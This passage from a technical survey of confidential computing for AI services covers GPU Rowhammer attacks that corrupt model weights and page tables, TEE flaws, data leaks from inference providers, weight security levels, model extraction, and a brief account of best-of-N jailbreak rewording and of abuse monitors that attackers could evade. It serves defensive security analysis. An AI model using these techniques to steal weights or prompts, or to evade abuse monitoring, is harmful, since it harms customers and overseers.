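| Fabricked | AMD Zen 5, with updates also listed for Zen 3 and Zen 4 | Firmware updates, advisory published April 2026 |
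| Staleus | AMD Zen 4 and Zen 5 | AMD security advisory |
| Mior | AMD Zen 5, possibly Zen 3 and Zen 4 | Security processor firmware dated August 2026, platform firmware planned for December |
| Skyfall | AMD EPYC server chips | Microcode dated August 2026, platform firmware planned for November |
| TDXRay | Three generations of Intel Xeon | Changes to guest software, better cache labels in future chips |
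| WireTap | Intel servers with DDR4 | Out of scope for Intel |
| TEE.fail | Intel and AMD servers with DDR5 | Out of scope for both vendors, complete fix needs new chips |
| DDRop | Intel and AMD servers with DDR5 | TDX's stronger integrity mode stops some of it, complete fix needs freshness checks |

Firmware and microcode updates can fix most of the flaws that let a host's software take over a virtual machine. But a cloud provider that wants to attack its customers has no reason to install them, so the customer has to set a minimum firmware version in the key broker's policy to keep outdated machines from receiving the key. Even then, customers are unprotected for a time after a flaw is found. Schlüter and colleagues reported Fabricked to AMD in August 2025, eight months before AMD published its advisory.

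Customers can fix leaks from their own software without waiting for a chip maker, and these fixes work no matter who runs the machine. They have to repeat the work when they change the tokenizer or the inference server, because a new version may use memory differently.

Customers still depend on whoever controls the data centre to prevent physical attacks. A well-guarded data centre makes it harder to install an interposer, but it does not protect a customer whose policy also accepts reports from machines elsewhere. Until chips with stronger memory protection are available, the company behind the assistant would have to release its model key only to machines in data centres it trusts.

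## Bit flips and leaks in GPU memory, and hardware that limits them

Most of the attacks on confidential virtual machines need control of the host or access to the server's wiring. An attacker may instead run a program on the same GPU as the victim. Cloud providers sometimes share a GPU among customers by time-slicing, in which each customer's program gets the whole card for a fraction of a second in turn while everyone's data stays in its memory. An intruder who gets code onto an inference server, for example through a malicious model file, can also run programs on the victim's GPU without renting time on it.

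A GPU's driver gives each program its own range of memory addresses, so one program shouldn't be able to read or change another's data. Since 2025, researchers have broken this separation on several Nvidia workstation cards by disturbing the memory chips.

### Rowhammer on a GPU

Memory chips store each bit as electric charge in a cell, and the cells are arranged in rows. Reading a cell activates its whole row, which makes neighbouring rows lose a little charge. The chip refreshes every row at regular intervals to restore the charge. In a Rowhammer attack, a program activates a row so often between two refreshes that a bit flips in a neighbouring row, which the program never has to access.

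In 2014, researchers described Rowhammer, an effect in which repeatedly activating rows of ordinary computer memory flips bits in nearby rows. Lin, Qu and Saileshwar (2025) reported the first such attack on a separate graphics card in *GPUHammer*. A GPU takes about four times as long as a CPU to fetch data from memory, so a single thread cannot activate rows fast enough to flip bits. The attack used many threads in parallel, which raised the activation rate about fivefold.

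The researchers also had to get past target row refresh, a defence inside the memory that tracks frequently activated rows and refreshes their neighbours early. On the RTX A6000 they attacked, it can track only 16 rows in each bank (a section of a memory chip), so they hammered 24 rows at once to leave some untracked. Each row received about 16,000 activations in the 23 milliseconds between refreshes, and the weakest bit they found needed 12,300 to flip. They spent 30 hours on each of four banks and found eight bits that flipped.

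### Why one bit can ruin a model

Many models store their weights as 16-bit floating-point numbers, with one bit for the sign, five for the exponent and ten for the fraction. For ordinary values, the weight is

w = (−1)^s × 2^(e − 15) × (1 + f/1024)

where s is the sign bit, and e and f are the exponent and fraction read as whole numbers. A weight of 0.5 has e = 14 and f = 0. The effect of a flip depends on where it lands:

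| Bit flipped | Sign | Exponent | Fraction | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 01110 | 0000000000 | 0.5 |
| Lowest fraction bit | 0 | 01110 | 0000000001 | 0.5005 |
| Top exponent bit | 0 | 11110 | 0000000000 | 32,768 |

The top exponent bit adds 16 to the exponent, so turning it on multiplies the weight by 2^16, or 65,536. That bit is 0 in every weight between −2 and 2, and trained weights are usually much smaller than 2. The model multiplies each weight by an input and adds up the results, so one enormous term dominates the sum, and the error passes into every later layer.

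Lin and colleagues tried this on five image-recognition models. Their attacking program freed the piece of memory containing a weak bit, and the memory manager immediately assigned it to the victim's program. They made up to 50 attempts on each model, with the weak bit in a different weight each time. The accuracy of one model, ResNet50, dropped from 80.26% to 0.08%, about the same as guessing among the test's 1,000 categories. Flips in a weight's fraction changed accuracy by less than a tenth of a percentage point.

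The attacker did not need to know which weights mattered. When the flip was in the top exponent bit, eight attempts were enough to cut the models' accuracy by more than 99% on average. But a customer would soon notice such damage, so the attack is useful mainly for sabotage.

### From one bit to the whole machine

Three attacks made public in April 2026 targeted the GPU's page tables rather than the weights. Page tables map a program's addresses to physical memory, and the GPU keeps them in its own memory, where Rowhammer can flip their bits.

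Suppose an entry in the attacker's page table points to page 1000. Flipping the right bit adds 4,096 to the page number, so the entry now points to page 5096. If the attacker has arranged for page 5096 to hold another of their page tables, their program can edit that table as if it were ordinary data. The attacker can then write entries that point anywhere in GPU memory, including to another customer's weights and prompts.

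It is difficult to get a page table next to memory the attacker can hammer, because the driver normally stores the two far apart. In *GDDRHammer*, Hu, Brown and colleagues created so many page table entries that the tables overflowed into the area for users' data. They also hammered the rows on both sides of a target and worked on six banks in parallel. Sixteen of the 17 A6000 cards they tested had flips, with an average of 1,032 per gigabyte. Only about 9% of the flips were in suitable places, but that was enough for the attack, which took 63 seconds on average once they had found a usable flip.

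Each page table entry also has a field that specifies whether the page is in the GPU's memory or the host's. By changing this field, Hu and colleagues gained access to all of the CPU's memory, and so to the whole machine. In *GeForge*, Wan, Guo and colleagues gained the same access by attacking the page directory, which points to the page tables. They redirected one of its entries to a fake page table they had written. They also attacked a cheaper desktop card, the RTX 3060, on which Tom's Hardware reports 1,171 bit flips.

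Both attacks on the host work only if the input–output memory management unit (IOMMU) is off. This unit restricts which parts of the host's memory a device can access, so it would block a GPU from reading all of it. *Rowhammer Attack Against NVIDIA Chips* (Schneier, 2026) quotes a report that the default BIOS settings leave the IOMMU off.

The third attack, *GPUBreach* (Lin, Yan and colleagues, 2026), works even with the IOMMU on. The GPU must still be able to write to some memory it shares with its driver on the host, and the driver trusts the data structures there. *GPUBreach* corrupts those structures to make the driver write outside its proper memory area, inside the Linux kernel, and obtains a command line with full administrator rights.

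GPUBreach also stole language model weights and cryptographic keys from GPU memory. Another test changed a single branch instruction in Nvidia's matrix arithmetic library, which reduced the accuracy of image models, in some cases to zero. A check of the weights would not detect this change. Remote attestation would not detect it either, because it measures software only when the software loads.

### How error correction can fail

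Nvidia had recommended error-correcting code (ECC) against Rowhammer since July 2025. The version on its workstation cards corrects one wrong bit in a block and detects two. A simple code with the same properties stores four copies of a single bit, so 0 becomes 0000 and 1 becomes 1111:

| Flips in 0000 | Memory contains | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0001 | Corrected to 0000 |
| 2 | 0011 | Error detected, but 0000 and 1111 are equally likely |
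| 3 | 0111 | "Corrected" to 1111 |

If three bits of 0000 flip, the result is one bit away from 1111, so it looks like a 1 with a single error. The correction then flips the last correct bit and reports success. Practical codes use far fewer extra bits, but any two valid blocks still differ in at least four places, so three flips can always bring a block within one bit of a wrong value.

On the A6000, ECC takes up 6.25% of the memory and slows programs by 3–10%, according to Hu and colleagues. Some customers therefore go without it. The GPUBreach team found two cloud providers that rented out A6000 and A4000 cards with ECC off by default.

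The first GPU attacks produced too few flips to put two or three in the same block. *GPUThor* (Lin, Qu and colleagues, 2026), presented at the ACM CCS security conference in November, produced far more. Earlier attacks had mostly hammered every row equally, including decoys meant only to occupy target row refresh. Hammering one row harder usually failed because the GPU merges repeated requests from the same group of threads into one activation. GPUThor prevents this merging by sending the requests from different groups and to different parts of the row.

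The team also found that target row refresh seems to act only about once every 72 refresh intervals, the periods of about 1.4 microseconds between refresh commands. GPUThor's pattern lasts six intervals. In the first five it hammers the chosen row 40 times among decoys, and in the sixth it hammers only decoys. The chosen row receives up to 110,000 activations between refreshes, 6.6 times as many as with GPUHammer.

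*GPUThor* advertises 500 to 23,500 times as many flips as earlier attacks, but this compares its most vulnerable card, an A5000, with other teams' A6000s. On the A6000 alone, it produced about 150 times as many flips per gigabyte as GDDRHammer:

| Attack | Cards with flips | Flips per GB on an A6000, ECC off | Conditions for control of the host |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPUHammer | A6000 | 16 | Not attempted |
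| GeForge | RTX 3060, A6000 | 18 | ECC off, IOMMU off |
| GPUBreach | A6000 | 45 | ECC off, IOMMU on or off |
| GDDRHammer | 16 of 17 A6000s | 758 | ECC off, IOMMU off |
| GPUThor | A4000, A4500, A5000, A6000 | 114,488 | Possible with ECC on, shown on the A6000 only |

With ECC off, the A5000 had about 378,000 flips per gigabyte, the A4500 about 75,000, and the A4000 about 73,000. Across four banks on each of the four cards, the team found 387 pairs of flips within 16 bytes and two groups of three, both on the A5000.

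### Taking control with ECC on

The team then turned ECC on for its own A6000 and hammered four banks. It recorded 94 errors that the card detected but could not correct, and one triple bit flip that the card wrongly corrected.

Nvidia does not disclose its error-correcting code, but the researchers inferred that one check byte protects each 16 bytes of data. That cannot be the full design if the code detects every double flip, because that would require at least nine check bits per 16 bytes. The experiments still show directly how the card behaves, and they led to two ways of taking over the host.

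The triple flip changed a page table without raising an alarm. The attacker could then continue as in GPUBreach and gain full control, even with both ECC and the IOMMU on. The result is serious, but it depends on a single triple flip on a single card.

Double flips were much more common, and 26 of the 94 were in places useful to an attacker. The card detects a double flip and shuts down every running program, but only after about 10 milliseconds. Until then, the attacker's program can keep using the corrupted page table. It needs less than one millisecond to give itself administrator rights on the host, and those rights remain after the GPU program is shut down. This method works only with the IOMMU off, and it assumes the attacker has already learned a kernel address through a side channel.

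Finding suitable bits without triggering an alert took about four days, and the attack itself took less than two minutes. The attacker can look for these bits by reading ECC's count of corrected errors, which is available to ordinary users, or by timing a program, which takes 7.6 milliseconds instead of 4.5 when the card has corrected an error.

Press accounts differ on how much GPUThor achieved. The Next Web's *GPUThor breaks the error correction Nvidia recommended against Rowhammer* states that the attack gained full control on all four cards with ECC on, while Root (2026), in *GPUThor*, an article for the security company Kaspersky, calls the attack "partially effective". The paper does not support the idea that ECC is still safe, but it does not support The Next Web's claim either, because three of the four cards were in cloud machines on which the researchers could not turn ECC on.

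An attacker who only wants to disrupt a service needs only to cause uncorrectable errors. With ECC on, the A6000 had about one per hour of hammering, and each required a reset. If a cloud provider takes 18 minutes to recover each time, the machine is unavailable for about 5.5 hours a day. The card also runs out of spare rows and marks itself as defective after nine such errors in one bank, which took 18 hours.

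After GPUThor, Nvidia advised using ECC together with the IOMMU, monitoring error reports and restricting untrusted programs, according to OffSeq's *New GPUThor attack defeats NVIDIA ECC protection for root access*. Combining ECC with the IOMMU helps because the attacker then depends on rare triple flips. Monitoring is less reliable, because the count of corrected errors largely stops rising after a few thousand and a silent triple flip does not trigger row replacement. A more complete defence would count activations for every row and refresh neighbouring rows before their bits flip, but that requires new memory chips or controllers.

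### Memory types without known flips

All the cards with published flips use GDDR6 memory and belong to Nvidia's Ampere generation, which dates from 2020. But not every such card is vulnerable. Lin and colleagues found no flips on the A10, an Ampere card that uses the same chip design as the A6000. They also found none on the following hardware:

- newer cards with GDDR6, such as the L4 and L40
- the RTX 4090, which has GDDR6X
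- the A30, which has HBM2, a type of stacked memory found in data-centre GPUs

Nobody has shown the A100 to be vulnerable. GPUHammer found no bit flips on an A100 with HBM2e memory, although it used a much weaker pattern. GPUThor did not test the A100. It argues that the card's better error handling would not stop an attack based on triple flips, but an attacker would first have to produce them.

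A GPU may also show no flips because its memory corrects them. The GDDRHammer and GeForge teams' *GPU Memory Exploits* page suggests that the error-correcting code (ECC) built into the memory of the A100 and H100 probably hides single flips. According to *GPUBreach*, Nvidia's security notice lists Ampere, Ada, Hopper and Blackwell as generations that may be affected. On present evidence, a data-centre GPU is still the safer choice for the law firms' assistant, especially if no other customer can run programs on it.

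### Partitioning a GPU and clearing its memory

Nvidia's Multi-Instance GPU (MIG) divides one data-centre card into up to seven parts, each with its own processing units, cache and section of memory. It prevents one customer's program from using another's share. It should also keep customers' memory rows apart, which would make Rowhammer between customers harder. The A100, H100 and Blackwell data-centre GPUs have MIG, but the workstation cards that GPUThor attacked, where the known bit flips occurred, do not.

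Dividing a GPU makes it less flexible. A customer cannot use a neighbour's idle capacity, and the smallest part of an 80-gigabyte H100 has 10 gigabytes of memory, too little for the 14 gigabytes of weights in a seven-billion-weight model. A company whose model fills several GPUs gains nothing from dividing them.

*TunneLs for Bootlegging* (2023) showed that MIG partitions on an A100 still share a cache for address translations. Two cooperating programs in different partitions could use this cache as a covert channel.

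Separation also fails if one program leaves behind data that another can read. Tyler Sorensen and Heidy Khlaaf disclosed such a flaw, LeftoverLocals, in January 2024. They read data that other programs had left in local memory, a small, fast working area on the GPU. Some GPUs from AMD, Apple, Qualcomm and Imagination did not clear this area between programs. On one AMD card, about 181 megabytes leaked for each question to a seven-billion-parameter model, enough to reconstruct the answer accurately. The researchers did not find the flaw on Nvidia's GPUs.

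Overwriting GPU memory before another program can use it stops leaks of old data, but takes a little time at each switch between programs. AMD responded to these leaks with an optional mode that overwrites the memory, and Nvidia's confidential mode also erases freed GPU memory. Clearing memory does not stop an attacker who can read it while the victim is using it.

### Memory tagging and CHERI

Partitioning separates customers, but a bug can also let an attacker misuse a program's own memory. Many serious flaws in drivers and servers written in C or C++ involve pointers, which are stored memory addresses. A program may follow a pointer past the end of the intended data or into memory it has already freed. Memory tagging and CHERI make the processor check pointers as the program runs.

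Arm's Memory Tagging Extension gives every 16 bytes of memory a four-bit tag and puts a matching tag in the unused upper bits of the pointer. If the two differ, the processor reports an error. With 16 possible tags, a wrong pointer has roughly a 1 in 16 chance of passing if the tags are random. The tags take up about 3% of memory, and the checks slow programs somewhat.

Some phones and Arm server processors have memory tagging. Intel and AMD announced a common memory tagging design for future processors in October 2025. For GPUs, Nvidia researchers proposed *Implicit Memory Tagging* (2023), which encodes the tag in the ECC check bits and so needs no extra memory. Nvidia's AI GPUs do not appear to offer it.

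CHERI, developed by the University of Cambridge and SRI International, replaces ordinary pointers with capabilities. A capability contains an address, the limits of the memory it may access, and permissions such as reading or writing. A hidden bit marks it as genuine, and the hardware clears this bit if a program tries to forge or alter the capability. The hardware always blocks an access outside the limits, which memory tagging may miss. To catch the use of freed memory, CHERI also needs software that finds and cancels old capabilities.

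CHERI capabilities are 128 bits long, while ordinary pointers are 64, and developers have to recompile their software and sometimes change it. The extra memory would matter little for a model's weights, which are long lists of numbers with few pointers. The larger obstacle is that the mainstream server processors and GPUs that run AI models do not have CHERI. Arm has built a research processor with it, called Morello, and other companies have designed small embedded chips.

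CHERI in the host's processor could stop the last step of GPUBreach, in which the driver writes outside the memory it is allowed to use. Neither CHERI nor tagging would stop the earlier steps. A corrupted page table changes which physical memory an address maps to after the pointer has passed its check, so the program still appears to be using its own memory.

They also can't protect against many of the inference server flaws described earlier. When SGLang ran Python code from a malicious chat template, for example, every pointer involved could have been valid.

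## Secure hardware in deployed AI services

AI companies use trusted execution environments to hide users' data from the company running the service or to hide a model's weights from whoever runs the machine. For example, lawyers who use an AI assistant to work on contracts care mainly about keeping those contracts private, while the company that sells the assistant also wants to stop anyone from copying its model.

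The same kind of hardware can protect both a lawyer's contract and the company's model weights, but different parties have to check it. The lawyer's device must verify the server before sending anything, and the company's key broker must verify it before releasing the key to the weights. A service can do one check without the other. For example, the company could run its model only on attested machines but still log every question on an ordinary web server in front of them.

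### A request to Apple's Private Cloud Compute

Apple introduced Private Cloud Compute (PCC) in 2024 for requests too demanding for a phone or laptop. Apple's *Private Cloud Compute* sets out the design. The servers use Apple's own chips and a cut-down version of its operating system. Suppose a phone needs the cloud to summarise a long conversation:

1. The phone prepares a request with the prompt, the choice of model and its settings. The routing information that goes with it does not identify the user or the device.
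2. The phone attaches a single-use credential, which proves that it may use the service without showing whose phone it is.
3. A relay run by another company passes the traffic on, so Apple does not see the phone's network address.
4. Apple's load balancer, which spreads work across servers, suggests a small group of servers likely to be free.
5. The phone checks each server's certificate and compares its measurements with a public log of Apple's software releases.
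6. It encrypts the request so that only servers that pass the check can open it. The relay and the load balancer carry ciphertext.
7. One server decrypts the request, runs the model, returns the answer and deletes the data.

The credential relies on blind signatures, which let Apple sign a token without seeing it. In the textbook version, Apple has a public key (n, e) and a private key d. The phone picks a token m and a random number r, and sends Apple m × r^e mod n. Apple signs this value by raising it to the power d:

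(m × r^e)^d = m^d × r mod n

The phone divides by r and keeps m^d, a valid signature on m. When Apple signs, it can check that the phone is eligible but cannot see m, so it cannot link the token to that phone later.

Hiding users' identities from the load balancer also limits the damage from a break-in, because an attacker who controls one server can't direct a particular person's requests to it. If each phone encrypted its request for 20 servers out of 10,000, one compromised server could decrypt about 0.2% of requests.

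Apple's administrators have no remote command line on these servers, no debugging tools and no general log. Only metrics that Apple has specified in advance can leave the servers. Each server creates new storage keys at every restart, which makes anything left on its disk unreadable.

Apple promises to publish every production software image within 90 days of logging it, or sooner if an update comes out. A release can therefore run for weeks before outsiders can examine it, although Apple cannot later remove it from the log undetected. Researchers get mostly compiled programs, with source code for some security-critical parts. *PCC* (2024), an assessment by the security company Trail of Bits, called the design exceptional. But Apple makes the chip, writes the software and certifies the servers, so users still have to trust Apple as a manufacturer.

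Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* describes how the company extended Private Cloud Compute to Google's data centres in 2026, using Intel TDX, Nvidia GPUs and Google's Titan security chip. Researchers have repeatedly attacked hardware used in this extension, so Apple keeps a public ledger of every Google machine in the fleet and requires evidence from at least two independent manufacturers for components that could leak user data. An attacker with a signing key taken from another Intel server would fail both checks. Apple introduced the protections gradually during a summer preview, so the first users did not have all of them.

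### How Google, Meta and Cohere compare

| Service | Hardware | How it hides who is asking | What outsiders can inspect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apple Private Cloud Compute | Apple chips, or Intel TDX with Nvidia GPUs | Outside relay and blind-signed credential | All production software images, some source code |
| Google Private AI Compute | AMD processors and Google's own AI chips | Outside relay | Technical brief and an outside review |
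| Meta Private Processing | AMD SEV-SNP with Nvidia GPUs | Outside relay and anonymous credential | Hashes of the software in an outside log, images for researchers |
| Cohere Model Vault, encrypted tier | Intel TDX or AMD SEV-SNP with Nvidia GPUs | Each customer has a separate deployment | Attestation reports, with source code planned |

Google launched Private AI Compute in November 2025 to run its Gemini models for features on phones. The security consultancy NCC Group reviewed it that year and found that timing in the relay could, under some conditions, help to identify a user. Google considered the risk low because many users' traffic mixes there. NCC Group also found three flaws in the attestation code, including ways to make the service unavailable, and Google said it was working on fixes. NCC Group concluded that Google had protected users' data well against everything except a decision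 by Google as a whole organisation to expose it. Users have some protection against such a decision if outsiders can examine the running software, which is why Apple's published images matter.

Meta's Private Processing lets WhatsApp users summarise messages with AI without showing them to Meta. Trail of Bits audited it before launch and found several serious flaws, which Meta fixed. In one, the virtual machine read some of its settings after the measurement, so a malicious host could have used them to insert code without changing the attestation report. Another could have let an attacker who obtained a server's key once keep presenting an old report. After the audit, Sardar found in research on attested TLS that an attacker could divert the connection to a compromised machine.

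Cohere's Model Vault gives each business customer a dedicated deployment, and its encrypted tier became available on September 16, 2026. *Cohere's Model Vault now encrypts AI inference* (Kerner, 2026) reports that every answer comes with an attestation report and that an Intel service compares the machine with reference values when it starts. Kerner could not establish whether the full verification also happens at each request. Cohere plans to publish the serving software so that auditors can confirm it does not log data. Until then, customers can confirm which program is running but must rely on Cohere's description of what it does.

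### Promises not to keep data

Most AI services protect prompts by contract. Under a policy called zero data retention (ZDR), the provider promises not to store prompts and answers after processing them. The provider's machines still handle the text unencrypted, and the customer usually cannot check whether anyone keeps a copy.

In *Three breaches, endless leaks*, Moore (2026) tested such promises for the industrial security company Dragos. From July to November 2026, Moore's team sent nearly two million prompts to widely used AI services. Each prompt contained a web link and fake credentials, including keys to empty Amazon cloud accounts. Each link and credential appeared in only one prompt, so any use of it revealed which prompt someone had read.

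Constantin (2026) reports in *Dragos planted 2m secrets in AI prompts and caught 3 hacked providers* that attackers were stealing data from three hosting providers, none of which knew. In the largest breach, the attackers took every request Dragos sent during a few short periods in late October. Within hours, they tested some of the keys planted in those requests and tried to add their own users to the accounts. At the other two providers, some of the stolen requests carried a zero-data-retention (ZDR) flag, which Moore wrote "doesn't help when the attacker is already inside."

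Other leaks happened without a break-in. Many customers reach models through a router, a service that forwards each request to one of many providers. *Dragos Canary Study* (McDaniel, 2026) reports that Dragos traced about 2,000 routes and found one router secretly forwarding requests to a marketplace where the cheapest seller got the work. A seller there could switch on logging and keep the prompts. One seller added about 1,000 hidden tokens to every prompt.

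Automated systems at MiniMax, a Chinese AI developer, opened the links in about two-thirds of the prompts that asked for no data collection or carried a zero data retention (ZDR) flag. MiniMax later explained that its security monitoring had extracted and stored links from some forwarded requests and visited some of them. According to *Data processing incidents at the inference providers behind OpenRouter* (2026), it disabled this link processing on the routes it had confirmed and deleted the stored links. MiniMax said it had found no sign of prompts reaching third parties, apart from the visits to the links.

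A visit to a link is weaker evidence of theft than a login with a stolen key, because an automatic scanner may open links to check for malware. But a visit still shows that software extracted part of a prompt the customer had marked as private. The method can't detect a thief who copies prompts without using anything in them, so the count of three breached providers is a minimum.

The router company OpenRouter responded by removing three providers and withdrawing ZDR status from 125 endpoints. An endpoint is one provider's access point for one model. OpenRouter's *Data Processing Incidents on Inference Providers* (2026) explains that the company removed some endpoints as a precaution and will now run similar tests itself.

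### Leaks from services with secure hardware

According to Miller (2026), in *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference*, one of the three removed providers was apparently Phala, which runs only TEE-based services. The attacker got in through Phala's monitoring dashboard, which was outside the TEE, and the breached server was running in a developer mode that bypassed the protection. Miller argues that a properly used TEE should have stopped the theft. A customer whose software refused to send a prompt without a valid attestation report might also have noticed the problem.

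At NEAR AI, another provider of private AI services, the TEE was on but the inference server inside it, SGLang, was vulnerable. Between November 6 and 8, 2026, an attacker used a bug in NEAR AI's proxy to reach an administrative function of SGLang that could run code. NEAR AI had never set the password that should have protected this function. NEAR AI's *Security Incident Report* (2026) acknowledges that the attacker could have watched requests on that server on November 8, including confidential ones. The attacker also downloaded account details for about 100 users and data from 18 agents that ran outside the TEE.

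NEAR AI's configuration was public, and outsiders had seen part of the problem. In August, the company teemoon, which makes an app for the service, noted that the administrative functions had no password. In September it noted that only the proxy protected them, but it missed the bug in the proxy and the function that could run code. Miller knows of only one professional audit of the software behind such services, zkSecurity's 2025 review of dstack.

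Resellers such as Venice add another security gap. Venice passes encrypted prompts to protected servers, but the key for encrypting the answer travelled in an unencrypted part of each request, which Venice's server rewrote. An insider at Venice could have substituted their own key and read the answers. Four volunteer reviews, including Miller's, had missed this.

### Protecting weights from the machine's operator

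Developers usually describe the security of their weights with a scale from RAND, a US research institute. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by Nevo, Lahav and colleagues, defines five security levels (SL) by the attackers that a developer could probably keep out:

| Level | Attackers | Budget for one operation |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Up to $1,000 |
| SL2 | Professionals looking for easy targets | Up to $10,000 |
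| SL3 | Criminal groups and insiders | Up to $1 million |
| SL4 | Leading state-level organisations, in routine operations | Up to $10 million |
| SL5 | The most capable of these, in top-priority operations | Up to $1 billion |

Nevo and colleagues recommended confidential computing, with weights that only a trusted execution environment (TEE) can decrypt. The TEE should run only audited, signed code that returns answers and never the weights. They also recommended keeping fewer copies of the weights, giving fewer people access and hardening every interface to the model, because a TEE protects only the copy inside it.

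The attacks of 2025 and 2026 make it harder to say which level a TEE helps a developer reach. The equipment for TEE.fail cost less than $1,000, which is within an amateur's budget on this scale. Getting that equipment into a guarded data centre costs far more, so how well a TEE protects against a physical attack depends largely on the building's security.

Pattern Labs and Anthropic's 2025 design paper applies the same approach to rented machines, which receive keys only after they pass attestation. An AI chip without its own TEE needs a bridge, a protected virtual machine on the CPU that controls the chip. An accompanying design from Anthropic places a small trusted program, called a loader, in an isolated virtual machine beside the chips. The loader accepts only inference programs signed by Anthropic's build system, so an engineer cannot start an altered version that copies the weights.

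By late 2026, the largest developers had described more uses of secure hardware than they had deployed. Miller notes that OpenAI announced in November that it was testing private inference. Anthropic said in 2025 that it limited the outgoing bandwidth of systems holding its weights. This limit makes a large theft slower and easier to notice, but it does not depend on a TEE.

Models need more protection as they become more capable. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, from September 2026, states that the company's Astra model can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without step-by-step human guidance. OpenAI requires stronger safeguards before it releases such a model, but someone who stole the weights could run the model without the safeguards that OpenAI applies on its own servers.

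Smaller developers increasingly send their weights to customers' own data centres. OPAQUE's Weight Custody Manifest is meant for this, as is DataEnclave, which Vast Data launched in September 2026 with Cohere among its first partners. *Vast Data launches confidential computing service for sensitive workloads* (Gillin, 2026) describes how a developer's original weights and a customer's additional weights can run together under separate keys, so neither side has to show its weights to the other. But the customer physically controls the machine, so this arrangement depends heavily on the hardware resisting interposers.

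### Copying a model through its answers

A customer can also imitate a model without touching the weights. The customer sends many prompts x₁, x₂, and so on, collects the answers y₁, y₂, and so on, and trains another model to give the same answers. Training adjusts the new model's weights θ to reduce

L(θ) = −Σ log q(yᵢ | xᵢ; θ)

where q is the probability that the new model assigns to answer yᵢ after prompt xᵢ. The sum is small when the new model finds the original's answers likely.

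A customer can train a model to imitate the original without access to its weights. The customer wrote the prompts and received the answers legitimately, and a trusted execution environment (TEE) has to deliver the readable answers the customer pays for. A developer can limit the number of requests or withhold the original model's token probabilities, which would teach the imitator more per answer than the text alone. Detecting the attempt is harder in a private service because the operator cannot read the prompts to check whether the customer is collecting answers systematically.

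### Chips that limit copying and use

In 2018, Brundage and colleagues imagined a chip that would delete the original model when someone copied it off the chip. No mainstream AI chip does this. Nobody can stop an operator from duplicating an encrypted file, so current systems control the decryption key instead. For example, a key broker could release the key to no more than five machines, but it cannot ensure that a machine later erases the weights unless the attested software does so.

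Short leases would limit the number of working copies of the weights, as long as attestation is reliable. The software inside the trusted execution environment (TEE) could renew its permission with the broker every hour and erase the weights if renewal was denied. An attacker who read the memory or forged an attestation report could still make a permanent copy, and the developer might not find out.

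Apple's servers come closer to the 2018 proposal for chips that let an organisation commit to certain behaviour. Each server runs only code that Apple has signed and approved for it, and Apple seals the case and activates a tamper switch before shipping. The public log and users' devices make it hard for Apple to change the software in secret. Apple uses this mechanism to protect privacy, but it could also hold an organisation to other rules, such as a limit on what a model may do. Nvidia's GPUs restrict much less, because they check the signature on their own firmware but then run whatever programs the owner loads.

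### Reasons to adopt secure hardware or wait

Price is a weaker objection to secure hardware than it was in 2018. Cohere charges nothing extra for the encrypted tier, and a well-configured server loses only a few per cent of its capacity. Customers also have stronger reasons to ask for proof. The Information's *Anthropic Data Fears* reported in September 2026 that Nvidia, Palantir and the consultancy Booz Allen Hamilton had demanded new guarantees or reduced their use of outside models.

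Some of these customers may prefer to run models themselves. Nvidia moved sensitive work to its own models, according to Kerner. Dragos thinks most teams should self-host only their most sensitive work. The cheapest complete machine on Dragos's list for self-hosting costs $6,950. TEE-based services remain a small part of the market. Miller estimates that they process at most 0.5% of the roughly 25 trillion tokens OpenRouter handles each day.

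A protected service is also harder to operate. If a lawyer's contract makes the assistant crash, an engineer would normally look at the contract and the server log. On a system like Apple's, the engineer can see neither, and has to reproduce the fault with invented data or ask the customer for the file. This creates pressure to keep a debugging mode, which can lead to a breach if it reaches a production server, as happened at Phala.

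Abuse is a more serious problem, because a service that hides prompts from its operator also hides those of a user planning a cyberattack. Software inside the TEE can refuse a single harmful request, but some attacks can be detected only across many requests. In a "best-of-N" attack, for example, someone rewords a blocked question hundreds of times until one version succeeds. To catch such attacks, the system has to store some information about earlier requests.

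From June 2026, business customers could use Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 model only if they let the company store their conversations for 30 days. *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic's Data Retention Policies* reports that many declined. The ARC Prize Foundation would not run its verified tests on the model because doing so would have exposed its private questions. In August, Anthropic proposed leaving the 30 days of data on the customer's own servers or with a cloud provider, where automated software would check it.

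OpenAI proposed Private Safety Processing, a system in which software examines related requests and reports only the type of activity it has detected. The data stays with the customer, or OpenAI stores it encrypted with keys its staff do not hold. OpenAI began introducing the system on September 22, 2026, according to Convective's *What Zero Data Retention Actually Buys You*. The analyst Sanchit Vir Gogia, quoted in CBINEWS's *OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用* (2026), considers the design feasible but hard to verify. He also points out that customers must investigate incidents themselves, because OpenAI receives the alert without the evidence.

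Attestation could make such monitoring easier to trust by proving which detection program reads the prompts and that the program can send out only a short label. Customers would need to see the program to know what triggers an alert, but an attacker could use the same information to avoid detection. A company might publish only the program's hash and let independent auditors examine the program privately, so customers could confirm that the audited version is running.

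Government agencies have given these services limited encouragement. NIST has drafted its prototype, and ANSSI remains cautious. In July 2026, Hong Kong's Digital Policy Office told government staff not to enter classified or personal data into external or public AI platforms. An agency under such a rule would have to run the model on its own premises to process such data, however good an outside provider's attestation was.

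## Testing the software around the model

The attack on NEAR AI succeeded because of flaws in the software around the model, which developers have to find by testing.

### Serious flaws of 2025 and 2026

Nvidia's inference server Triton, in which Wiz found a route to full takeover, had other flaws in 2025. Trail of Bits' *Uncovering memory corruption in NVIDIA Triton (as a new hire)* (2025) describes two that let a remote attacker crash the server and might have allowed a takeover. Automated tools had flagged the code, but a researcher had to work out by hand that sending a request in chunks could exploit it. Zero Day Initiative's *(Pwn2Own) NVIDIA Triton Inference Server IPC Push Out-Of-Bounds Write* (2025) describes a flaw in the handling of internal messages that could let an attacker make Triton write past the end of a buffer without logging in.

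In *NVIDIAScape*, Wiz traces the container escape it reported in July 2025 to the Container Toolkit's mishandling of hooks, which are small programs that run while a container starts. SC Media's *3-line exploit revealed for critical NVIDIA Container Toolkit flaw* reports that the attack needed only a three-line container description and a malicious library.

In February 2026, vLLM had a flaw that could let an attacker run code on the server. Operating systems place a program's data at random addresses so that attackers cannot easily target it. When vLLM received an invalid image, its error message included a memory address, which reduced the number of possible locations from 4 billion to about eight, according to Averlon's *CVE-2026-22778*. The attacker could then exploit an overflow in an image decoder. Orca Security notes that the attack could arrive as a link to a crafted video.

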